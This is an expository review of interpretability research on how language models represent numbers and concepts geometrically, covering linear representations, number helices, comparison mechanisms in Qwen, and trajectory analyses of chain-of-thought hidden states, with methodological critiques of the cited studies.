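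This account is compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed which day the model read from the question, and Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer after the model had worked it out. The calendar circles describe the input and the output, while the calculation between them uses ordinary numbers. The account does not require the state to pass through September, October, November, December and January on the way to February.

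## How models compare numbers

A model needs only the order of 6 and 8 to find the larger, although adding them requires an exact result. Numbers don't wrap around as weekdays do, so positions along a single straight direction could be enough for comparison. The view that models represent concepts as straight directions predates the work on curves and still has good evidence for it.

### The case for straight directions

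Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". They note that "linear" can mean that all such pairs differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it. They derive how these three meanings are related at the last layer.

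With $h$ for the last-layer state and $w_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$, the softmax gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen})}{p(\text{king})} = h \cdot (w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}})$$

If the difference has the same direction $g$ for every male–female pair, then $g$ works as a probe, because each pair's log-odds equal $h \cdot g$ times a positive factor that depends on the pair.

Steering needs a different vector. Adding $s$ to $h$ raises the log-odds of one word over another by the dot product of $s$ and the difference between their unembedding vectors. Suppose the direction from male to female is $g = (1, 0)$ and the direction from English to French is $g' = (1, 1)$. Adding $g$ raises the log-odds of female over male words by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of French over English words by 1. Adding $s = (1, -1)$ has the same effect on gender and no effect on language.

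The causal inner product connects the two vectors. It replaces the ordinary product $g \cdot g'$ with $g^\top M g'$, and chooses $M$ so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. The steering vector is then $s = Mg$. Park, Choe and Veitch assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, one such concept gives no information about another. For example, knowing that the word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows down $M$, and they take the simplest remaining option, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors. In the example,

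$$\mathrm{Cov}(w) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Mg = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each small step of dual steering solves nearly the same equation, except that its covariance matrix weights tokens by the model's current probabilities instead of equally.

In LLaMA-2 7B, word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts aligned much better with a common direction than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male–female direction did not. After "Long live the", steering towards female made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

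Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. That is weaker evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which even random concepts were nearly perpendicular.

The theory covers only the last layer and needs pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a concept such as truthfulness has no such pairs. The evidence for earlier layers comes from experiments. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for the principal component that best separated two languages at each layer, in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, moving the state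 along this component raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost zero to 99.4%. A random move of the same length produced 2.7%. The move along the component was five times the average distance between the two languages, well beyond the usual range of states.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version, models represent all features as straight directions, and in the weak version, they represent some features this way. The circles that models use to represent weekdays are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because even if one feature isn't a straight direction, others could be. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model uses a straight direction for a particular feature in a particular computation.

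### Numbers on a helix

Numbers are a good test because their hidden states have both straight and circular parts. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

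where $C$ is a fitted matrix. With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while it advances along a line. The full formula has four circles and one line.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the state at that number with either the correct number's real state or a reconstruction of it, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The real state raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix by 7.21. Nine principal components, the same number of dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13. The four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so addition relies mostly on the circles.

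Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, as on a clock. For 37 + 25 on the circle of period 10, the angles are 252° and 180° (after removing full turns). They add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the angle for numbers ending in 2. The circle of period 100 narrows this down to 62. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the last token, and feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and the evidence for the method was weaker in Llama.

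Researchers also tested whether GPT-J could have added numbers using their positions along a line. A line fitted to its number states had an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions on it gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of problems with sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right. An error of 2 in each number is enough to change a sum from 62 to 66, but it cannot change which of 60 and 10 is larger.

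The circles are also poorly suited to comparison. 10 and 60 are at the same point on the circle of period 10, and 99 is next to 0 on the circle of period 100. The order of the numbers is in the straight part, which contributed little to addition.

### Two numbers in one plane

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses this order when it completes prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Hindupur and colleagues mapped its hidden states on 2,000 such prompts, made from 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders. At layer 13, the states for the first number lie on a curve, and they are in numerical order along a direction the researchers call $u$. In tests on 400 new examples, copying only the component along $u$ from another prompt changed the answer as predicted 94% of the time.

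At the second number, an attention head in layer 14 looks back to the first, whatever its value, and copies its magnitude. The state at the second number then contains

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ increase with the numbers, though not in equal steps.

The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08, so the pair (60, 10) gives a different point from (10, 60). A diagonal separates pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. When Claude breaks lines, a diagonal similarly separates words that fit on the line from words that don't. When Hindupur and colleagues set the two coordinates to chosen values, Qwen's answer changed roughly as we would expect from this geometry.

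The table shows how often each patch made Qwen begin its answer with the predicted digit. In the first column of results, the source and base prompts differ in the first number, and in the second column, they differ in the second number.

| Part of the state copied | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, at the first number | 94.0% | – |
| $v_1$, at the second number | 71.0% | – |
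| $v_2$, at the second number | – | 79.0% |
| Plane containing $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| One direction after layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.5% |

A plane in a space of 3,584 dimensions therefore works almost as well as the whole state. When the second number differs, the plane succeeds on 94.0% of complete answers and the whole state on only 11.5%, because the whole state also carries over a digit from the source prompt.

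### From local comparisons to an answer

Qwen decides which number is larger in two stages, although a single straight boundary in the plane would be enough. Neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 14 respond only in parts of the plane. Some detect that the numbers are in a certain range, and others compare them within a limited range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these signals and, across the whole range, respond according to which number is larger. They write the result along a single direction, the last one in the table.

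Hindupur and colleagues ranked the 37,888 neurons in these two blocks by their estimated effect on the answer, once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each block, were in the top 20 of both rankings. Patching the plane had much less effect when these 12 were held at their original values. Much of the plane's influence on the answer therefore passes through them.

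Qwen represents the two numbers on separate axes, and its answer depends on which side of a boundary the result falls on. This comparison does not require the state to move along the curve of numbers from 10 to 60.

Hindupur and colleagues stress that their patches show only that changing these directions is enough to change the answer. Qwen might still answer correctly without them by using other parts of the network. They also acknowledge that distributed alignment search, which they used to find several of the directions, can find shortcuts. When they applied it to the second number, it found a direction that partly encoded the outcome of the comparison, so they used a principal component for $v_2$ instead. For $u$, a second search from a different starting point gave almost the same direction, so the first result is unlikely to be an accident.

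Caution about $u$ is warranted partly because copying the whole state at the first number succeeded only 7.2% of the time. Something else in the state must counteract the change along $u$ when both come from the source prompt. The successful patches along $u$ also create a combination of features that Qwen would not normally produce, such as the magnitude of 99 with the other features of 12.

The final direction in the table is less general than its role suggests. Hindupur and colleagues fitted it on cases where the first number differed, and its success rate falls from 100% to 65.5% when the second number differs instead. A direction that encoded only which position holds the larger number should work equally well in both cases.

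The test pairs were also fairly easy, because the two numbers always had different first digits and were at least 10 apart, so a rough sense of magnitude was enough. Qwen answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers, including 61 and 60, but these experiments don't show whether it uses the same method for close pairs. It could, for instance, compare the final digits separately.

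### Three numbers

With three numbers, Qwen appears to repeat the procedure. At each number after the first, it computes a yes-or-no signal for whether that number is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, the signal is yes at 70 and no at 20. At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 combines the signals. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model could then find the answer by searching backwards for the last yes, here at 70, but they leave this step to future work.

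The evidence for three numbers is weaker. Patches changed the final answer too rarely to be informative, so the researchers measured how much the patches shifted the scores of the possible answers. At the third number, patching along the directions for the first and third numbers had clear effects, while patching along the direction for the second had little. This fits the account, since Qwen has already compared the first two numbers by then.

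### Separating order from identity

To give the maximum, a model has to find the largest number and write it out. The direction used for comparison may therefore be only one part of a number's representation. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) examines this in a small model that outputs the largest number so far at every position. For the input 300, 120, 400, 250, it should output 300, 300, 400, 400.

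The model has one attention layer and no feed-forward block. Each number $i$ from 1 to 1,000 has an input vector $E_i$ and an output vector $U_i$, both with 128 entries, and these are all that the model learns. When the current number is $q$, the attention score of an earlier number $k$ is proportional to $E_q \cdot E_k$. If nearly all the attention goes to the largest number $m$, correct answers require

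$$E_q \cdot E_m > E_q \cdot E_k, \qquad E_m \cdot U_m > E_m \cdot U_j$$

for every smaller number $k$ in the input and every wrong answer $j$.

The simplest way to meet the first condition is to put all the input vectors along one direction $p$ and make them longer for larger numbers, so that $E_i = a_i p$. The score is then proportional to $a_q a_k$, which always increases with $k$. This product is ideal for finding a maximum, but it didn't work for line breaking, where the score has to peak near the end of the line.

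But this arrangement can't meet the second condition. The score for answer $j$ would be $a_i\,(p \cdot U_j)$, so the answer with the largest $p \cdot U_j$ would have the highest score for every $i$, and the model would always write the same number even after finding the right one.

The input vectors therefore need something besides the order, though it doesn't have to be a curve. Hindupur, Fel and Ba give the example of vectors $E_i = (a_i, 1)$, which lie on a straight line that misses the origin. With $U_j = (2a_j, -a_j^2)$, the score for answer $j$ is

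$$2a_i a_j - a_j^2 = a_i^2 - (a_i - a_j)^2$$

which is highest when $j = i$. For $a = 1, 2, 3$ and $i = 2$, the scores are 3, 4 and 3.

The trained vectors nevertheless lay on a curve. Their first principal component accounted for about 70% of the variance and increased almost steadily with the number. Hindupur, Fel and Ba used it as $p$ and split each vector into an order component along $p$ and a remainder $r_i$, which they expected to carry the number's identity:

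$$E_i = a_i p + r_i, \qquad (E_m - E_k) \cdot E_q = (a_m - a_k)\,a_q + (r_m - r_k) \cdot r_q$$

The order component determines the result of the comparison if the first term on the right is larger than the absolute value of the second. This was true for about 99% of all combinations of $q$, $m$ and $k$, but for only 45% of those in which $m$ and $k$ were consecutive numbers.

### Swapping one component at a time

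Suppose the input is 1, 300, 120, 400, and the researchers patch the 300 with all or part of the vector for 405. If the two components have separate roles, the outputs from the second position on should be:

| Component copied from 405 | Expected outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 300, 300, 400 |
| Order | 300, 300, 300 |
| Identity | 405, 405, 400 |
| Both | 405, 405, 405 |

If the patch transfers only the order of 405, the patched number should be judged larger than 400 but still read as 300. If it transfers only the identity, the number should read as 405 but be judged smaller than 400.

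Patching the order component transferred order at 40% of the relevant positions and identity at under 1%. Patching the identity component transferred identity at 92% and order at under 3%. Patching the whole vector transferred both almost every time.

Order may have transferred at only 40% of positions because the source number was often just above its competitors, as 405 is above 400. The patched number then usually got the highest attention score, but attention was spread too evenly for the model to output it. A second experiment took a number 10 below the current maximum and replaced its order component with that of a new, larger maximum. In 87% of the examples, the model then output the lower number, which is like outputting 290 after seeing 300.

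The researchers also patched along the second principal component and along random directions. Neither kind of patch transferred either property, but these patches were much smaller, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

### A good probe in the wrong direction

A linear probe predicted the number from these vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with $p$, so it was a poor estimate of the direction the model used to compare numbers.

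Such a mismatch can arise even with simple data. Suppose a vector's first entry is the number plus some unrelated quantity $e$, and its second entry is $e/4$. Subtracting four times the second entry from the first recovers the number exactly, so the ideal probe is $(1, -4)$. But increasing the number moves the vector along $(1, 0)$, and the cosine between these two directions is 0.24.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why a probe and a steering vector need not point the same way, although both are stored as lists of equal length. A probe is a rule for turning a state into a number, while a steering vector is a displacement between states. If $A$ stretches or rotates the hidden states, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. In the small model, the displacement from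 the average vector of the smaller half of the numbers to that of the larger half had a cosine of 0.988 with the order direction $p$, making it a far better guide to $p$ than the accurate probe was.

### Crystal or clay

Hindupur, Fel and Ba contrast two views of manifolds and suggest that the right one depends on the operation. On the "crystal-like" view, a manifold is a single object, and interventions have to respect its shape. The success of manifold steering and the rotation of one curve onto another in line breaking both support this view. On the "clay-like" view, a manifold has components with different uses, and a computation that needs only the order can flatten the manifold onto a line.

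The studies of larger models fit this suggestion. GPT-J adds mainly with the circles in its number representation, and Qwen compares numbers with a direction that preserves their order. But these are different models, and Qwen splits numbers into digits, while GPT-J has a single token for each number used in the experiments. A better test would use one model and check whether changing the circles affects sums but not comparisons, and whether changing the straight part affects comparisons but not sums.

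Hindupur, Fel and Ba acknowledge that results from the small model don't show how common such a split is in large ones. The small model learned a single task from random numbers, so its vectors had to support only comparison and output. A language model uses the same hidden states for many purposes, and the direction that matters for comparison may not be the first principal component.

The small model compares numbers through its attention scores, whereas Qwen uses attention to bring the numbers together and feed-forward neurons to compare them. When Hindupur, Fel and Ba based the attention scores on distances between vectors instead of products, the order direction disappeared. The first principal component then accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, yet 96.3% of the model's outputs were still correct. Learning to find a maximum therefore doesn't always produce the split, which depends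 on how the network makes the comparison.

Qwen's behaviour matches half of the split. Patching $u$ changes which number Qwen selects but not how it writes that number, so the answer in the original example is 3, not 60. Showing the other half would require a patch that makes Qwen write a different number while still selecting the same position.

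## Chain of thought as a path through hidden states

For harder problems, models usually write out their reasoning step by step, in what is called a chain of thought. The hidden states then form a path across tokens that can be thousands of states long, so this is the natural place to look for reasoning as movement. Researchers have claimed that the logic of an argument shapes this path and that models reason well when the path is compact. Both claims are specific enough to test.

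### Position, velocity and curvature

Zhou and colleagues split an argument into steps of about a sentence each. The position at step $t$ is a vector $y_t$, the average of the last-layer states of the tokens in that step. Attention gives these states access to the earlier steps too. The velocity is the difference between successive positions, $y_{t+1} - y_t$. For curvature, they use Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius $R$ of the circle through three successive points:

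$$\kappa_t = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{2\sin\theta}{\|y_{t+1} - y_{t-1}\|}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two velocities.

A path through the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) has velocities (3, 0) and (0, 4), which are at right angles, so $\sin\theta = 1$. The first and third points are 5 apart, so the curvature is 2/5 = 0.4 and the circle through all three points has a radius of 2.5. If the third point were (6, 0), the path would be straight and the curvature zero. Curvature also depends on scale. If all distances were ten times as large, the turn would still be a right angle but the curvature would be 0.04.

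### The same argument about weather and finance

GPT-5 generated the texts by writing 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps and rewriting each for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One argument starts with "if A then B" and "if B then C". A later step adds A as a premise, and B and then C follow. In the weather version, moisture converges over a city, so thunderclouds develop, so heavy rain falls. In the finance version, a firm's earnings comfortably exceed its interest costs, so it can pay its interest, so the bank approves a loan.

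Zhou and colleagues fed these texts to five Qwen models and one Llama model, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Qwen3 0.6B. Each number is the average similarity between texts that have the same logic, topic or language, measured by cosine similarity for position and velocity and by correlation for curvature.

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
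| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Position, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Language has the largest effect on position, while logic has the largest effect on velocity and curvature. The other models gave similar results, with same-logic scores of 0.15 to 0.19 for velocity and 0.46 to 0.58 for curvature. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the path's velocity, and they regard this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view that language models reproduce the surface patterns of language without understanding it.

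### Could sentence templates explain the result?

Texts with the same logic also have the same kinds of sentence in the same order. In both versions of the argument above, the first two steps are "if … then" sentences, the fifth is a plain statement of fact, and the sixth is a conclusion that cites steps 1 and 5 by number. The German versions use "wenn … dann" and cite the same step numbers. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to start every step with its number in brackets and to keep the same dependencies between steps.

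A model that represented only the topic and the type of sentence would produce much the same pattern. Suppose each position is the sum of a topic vector and a sentence-type vector, where weather is (10, 0), finance is (0, 10), a conditional sentence is (1, 0) and a statement of fact is (0, 1). When each text moves from a conditional to a statement of fact, the weather text goes from (11, 0) to (10, 1) and the finance text goes from (1, 10) to (0, 11). The starting positions have a cosine similarity of only 0.10, but both velocities are (−1, 1), so their similarity is 1. Subtracting successive positions removes whatever stays constant through a text, such as its topic and language, and leaves whatever changes from sentence to sentence, which includes the wording as well as the logic.

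Zhou and colleagues don't specify how they shuffled the texts, so it's unclear whether the shuffled texts rule this out. If every text got its own random order, the sentence types would no longer line up between texts, and the similarity would collapse under either explanation. If all versions of an argument got the same new order, the sentence types would still line up, and the collapse would count against the template explanation. Using four languages is a partial control because it rules out an explanation based on particular English words, but the translations still share step numbers and the order of sentence types.

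Two more direct controls would be to express the same logic in varied prose, without numbers or fixed connectives, or to keep the templates and break the logic. For example, step 6 could cite steps 1 and 5 for a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Zhou and colleagues report neither control. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) later used their curvature measure to compare architectures at reasoning depths of 6 to 11. Similarity stayed stable in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, but drifted markedly in a Qwen model. That study assumes curvature reflects logic, so it can't settle whether templates are responsible.

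The models in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment also did no reasoning of their own, because they only read arguments that GPT-5 had written. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their theory to understanding. They do not relate the geometry to whether a model's answers are correct.

### A smooth curve through any points

Zhou and colleagues call the path a flow and assume that the positions lie on a smooth curve. A smooth curve can be drawn through any finite series of distinct points, even the positions for the shuffled texts. They acknowledge that no experiment could rigorously verify the assumption, because there are no positions between one token and the next. As an informal check, they plotted the size of each step for six answers to one maths problem and saw no abrupt jumps.

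They also construct a curve by fading in each token, multiplying its input vector by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The points between real texts correspond to partly present tokens, which the model never receives in normal use. The proof is also incomplete because it covers only stretches where the number of tokens is fixed. Adding a token, even one with a vector of zeros, gives attention one more position to divide its weight among, so the path can jump.

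Plots can make a path look more orderly than it is. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which every step is independent of the ones before. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly perpendicular. If the average squared step length is 1, the dot product of the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is therefore close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. The principal components of such a walk are waves. For a walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and the share of the variance that it holds is

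$$\rho_k = \frac{1/k^2}{\sum_{j} 1/j^2} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%. If $c$ is the cosine for the first component, the cosine for the second is $2c^2 - 1$, so a plot of the two is a parabola. A random path therefore looks like a smooth arc that seems to need only two dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a random path of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves very closely. They were studying how a network's weights change during training, but the mathematics applies to any random path that has far more dimensions than steps. An argument of 16 steps in a space of 1,000 dimensions meets that condition, but an answer with thousands of tokens may not.

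### The reasoning health score

The claim about compactness comes from Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*. They gave models general-knowledge questions and recorded the hidden state of each generated token. For each answer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last-layer states from each state's distances to its 20 nearest neighbours. The estimate was often below ten, although each state has hundreds or thousands of entries.

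A low dimension estimate does not by itself indicate organized reasoning. In a high-dimensional random walk, the distance between two points grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. The number of points within distance $r$ of a given point therefore grows as $r^2$, so a neighbour-based method would estimate a dimension of about 2 even for a random walk through thousands of dimensions.

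Ma and colleagues agree that low dimension is not enough, since models with more compact paths did not consistently reason better. They add a measure called information volume. If an answer has $T$ tokens, the states have $d$ entries, and the columns of $Z$ are the states minus their average, it is

$$V = \tfrac12 \log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{T} ZZ^\top\right) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \log(1 + d\,\sigma_i^2)$$

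where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along principal component $i$. The volume is small if the states barely move and large if they spread widely in many directions. The score combines it with two dimensions:

$$H = \log(D_{\text{world}}) \cdot \frac{V}{e^{0.1\,D_{\text{stim}}}}$$

$D_{\text{stim}}$ is the dimension of the path, and each extra dimension lowers the score by about 10%. $D_{\text{world}}$ is the estimated dimension of the model's input embeddings and is meant to measure how many concepts the model can represent. The score uses no answer keys, but its rank correlation with published benchmark results was above 0.9 on every benchmark tested.

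### Is the score measuring size?

The models came from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and versions of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Ma and colleagues list seven models in the last two families but give only a range of sizes for the first two, so the total is probably no more than about 20. Within each family, larger models tend to have wider hidden states and better benchmark results. A ranking by parameter count might therefore correlate with the benchmarks almost as well, but Ma and colleagues don't report that comparison.

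The width $d$ also appears in the formula for $V$. Suppose two models produce paths of the same shape, with a variance of 1 in each of ten directions. $V$ is $5\ln(897) = 34.0$ at a width of 896, as in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and 45.1 at a width of 8,192, as in the largest. Ma and colleagues found that $D_{\text{world}}$ was close to the width in every model, so $\ln D_{\text{world}}$ also rises, from about 6.8 to 9.0. The larger model's score is therefore 76% higher, although the paths have the same shape.

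Two other quantities can raise $V$ without better reasoning. One is the length of the hidden-state vectors, which tends to grow with depth. This could explain why $V$ increased from layer to layer, which Ma and colleagues interpret as growing information. The other is the number of tokens in the answer, which is usually larger for models trained to reason. An answer of 100 tokens can spread in at most 99 directions, while one of 1,000 tokens can spread in up to 999.

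As one control, Ma and colleagues shuffled the order of the states in each path and recalculated the dimension and the volume. They report that their controls did not reproduce the compact structure, but neither formula depends on the order of the states, so this shuffle can't change the result. Either the description is inaccurate or the control tested nothing. Because the score ignores order, it also can't show whether a path leads anywhere.

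A fairer test would compare models of the same width. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-14B but was given extra training on reasoning. If the reasoning model scored higher in such pairs, with answers cut to equal length, size could not explain the difference.

### Longer paths are less direct

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) did use matched pairs, though with different measurements. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size and family. Each model solved 500 problems in programming, 500 in mathematics and 500 in Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true). The researchers recorded every tenth state at five layers and calculated the directness of the path, which is the straight-line distance from start to finish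 divided by the length of the path.

Harder problems had less direct paths, but this alone doesn't show that the models were wandering. Harder problems also lead to longer answers, and longer paths are less direct for purely mathematical reasons. A random walk of $T$ equal steps in many dimensions ends about $\sqrt T$ steps from its start, so its directness is about $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

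Gjølbye and colleagues therefore fitted the relation between directness and the logarithm of the answer's length for each model, and examined the residuals. The correlation between difficulty and directness then reversed sign in all three domains, so answers to harder problems followed more direct paths than expected for their length. The table gives the median correlation between difficulty and this corrected directness.

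| Domain | Reasoning models | Matched ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Reasoning training is associated with a clearly different path only in programming, and even there the correlation doesn't show what the model is doing differently. Correlations were stronger where annotations of the written reasoning found more changes of strategy and more remarks about uncertainty, so the geometry may partly reflect the kind of text the model was writing. The reversal also matters for other studies, because any comparison of paths of different lengths can give the wrong sign if it doesn't account for length.

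### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on legal, scientific, programming and mathematical questions. The paper's main finding is that legal reasoning "crystallizes" in the larger model. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 501 to 274 for law, hardly changed for science (237 and 235), and stayed at 501 for mathematics.

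These numbers measure the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. At most, they show that the larger model represents legal questions more compactly.

The repeated 501 is also suspicious because it appears for two subjects and for models with widths of 4,096 and 8,192. The software probably calculated only 500 components and returned 501 when these didn't reach 95%. If so, the true number for mathematics could have changed a lot between the models without anyone noticing.

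A second measurement may have a similar problem. Anderson divides the number above by the typical number of components for the states within one answer. For law, this ratio fell from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one, which Anderson describes as the manifold untangling itself. But the ratio of 9.82 implies 51 components per answer (501 divided by 9.82), as do the ratios for mathematics in both models and for science in the smaller model. This is expected if the software had a limit of 50. The ratio for law in the larger model implies about 280 components, so no such limit can have applied there. If the limit applied to law only in the smaller model, most of the apparent untangling comes from a change in how the software measured the paths.

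One result does concern the written reasoning. Each step of the path goes from one token to the next, and the average cosine similarity between consecutive steps was between −0.40 and −0.42 for every subject and both models. A smooth path would give a value near 1 and a random walk a value near 0, so the negative values mean that these paths zigzag. Anderson suggests that this happens because the attention and feed-forward blocks pull in opposite directions, but those blocks act across layers, while the zigzag is across tokens.

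A simpler explanation is that each state mostly reflects its own token. If the states were independent points scattered around a centre, a step away from the centre would usually be followed by a step back. For states with a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours, falling to $\rho^2$ two tokens apart and so on, the expected similarity in many dimensions is

$$\frac{2\rho - 1 - \rho^2}{2(1-\rho)} = -\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

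This is −0.5 for independent states and −0.4 for a correlation of 0.2. The last-layer path from token to token therefore looks more like a series of weakly related points than a flow. Zhou and colleagues average over whole sentences, which smooths out much of this variation.

Anderson also trained a network to predict an answer's final state from its first two states. A decoder then identified the correct legal category from this prediction 63.6% of the time, 10 percentage points above the baseline. This suggests that the outcome is partly predictable from the question. If so, some of the written reasoning may be unnecessary for the answer.

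### When an intermediate result becomes easy to read

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked individual intermediate results in the hidden states, which studies of whole paths don't reveal. They could do this because they chose a task with a known structure. The model evaluated nested Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", with up to 31 operations. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning got 99% of the final answers right when it worked through the operations in writing and 59% when it had to answer immediately, so it needed the written steps to answer reliably.

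For each operation, Chun and colleagues took the hidden states from 256 expressions at the same point in the written answer and split them into two groups by whether the operation's result was true or false. They then measured how many random dimensions they had to keep for a flat boundary to separate the groups. Their score, called manifold capacity, is higher when fewer dimensions are needed. With random labels, 256 points would need about 128 dimensions, because a flat boundary in $N$ dimensions can usually separate up to about $2N$ randomly labelled points.

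Capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote that operation's result, fell back almost to the random level, and rose again when a later operation used the result. A linear probe could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues interpret this as the difference between keeping information and having it ready for use. Random dimensions mostly capture high-variance directions, so a result that takes up a shrinking share of the variance would lose capacity but remain decodable.

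The first peak is partly unavoidable, because just before the result the model is about to write "True" or "False", and its last layers have to separate the two cases. Chun and colleagues tested whether the second peak appears only because the model is about to repeat the earlier results. They had the model write a row of asterisks in place of the intermediate logic, and the peak remained. Some of this peak could still come from correlations between results, since "A and B" can be true only if A is true.

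The same rise and fall appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task that required comparing facts from a short description of an applicant with a list of criteria. The dimension of the states stayed around ten throughout, similar to the low value Ma and colleagues found. But the direction that separates true from false while the model works out a result differed between operations, so the model does not seem to move back and forth along a single axis for the truth of the current step. Chun and colleagues didn't alter any states, so it is not known whether the model needs the high capacity to use a result.

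### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If good reasoning has a characteristic path, its shape should help predict whether an answer is right. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on question-answering benchmarks by measuring the speed, acceleration and curvature of the path across layers for each candidate answer in the datasets. These measures usually did better than chance, but none consistently matched the model's own accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, they fell well short on most benchmarks.

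They then trained a small neural network to classify answers from the full sequence of changes across layers and tokens. The table gives its accuracy on eight other benchmarks after training on one set of school science questions.

| Classifier input | Accuracy on other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One middle layer, linear probe | 70.5% |
| Changes at one layer, across tokens | 70.4% |
| Changes at the final token, across layers | 73.7% |
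| All changes, ignoring their order | 73.2% |
| All changes, in order | 79.3% |

The row for one layer across tokens is closest to the paths that Zhou and Ma study, and its result is no better than the probe's. The full path transfers better, but its lead over the probe shrinks from 8.8 to 4.2 percentage points without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The full-path classifier reached 96.9% on BoolQ, although the same method reached only 85.1% when trained on BoolQ itself. This odd result suggests that the classifier picked up some cue in the format.

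The classifier also doesn't show which features of the path it uses. Damirchi and colleagues called these features "geometric invariants" in the abstract of an earlier version and "structural patterns", a weaker claim, in the version published in July 2026. They leave reasoning written by the model itself to future work.

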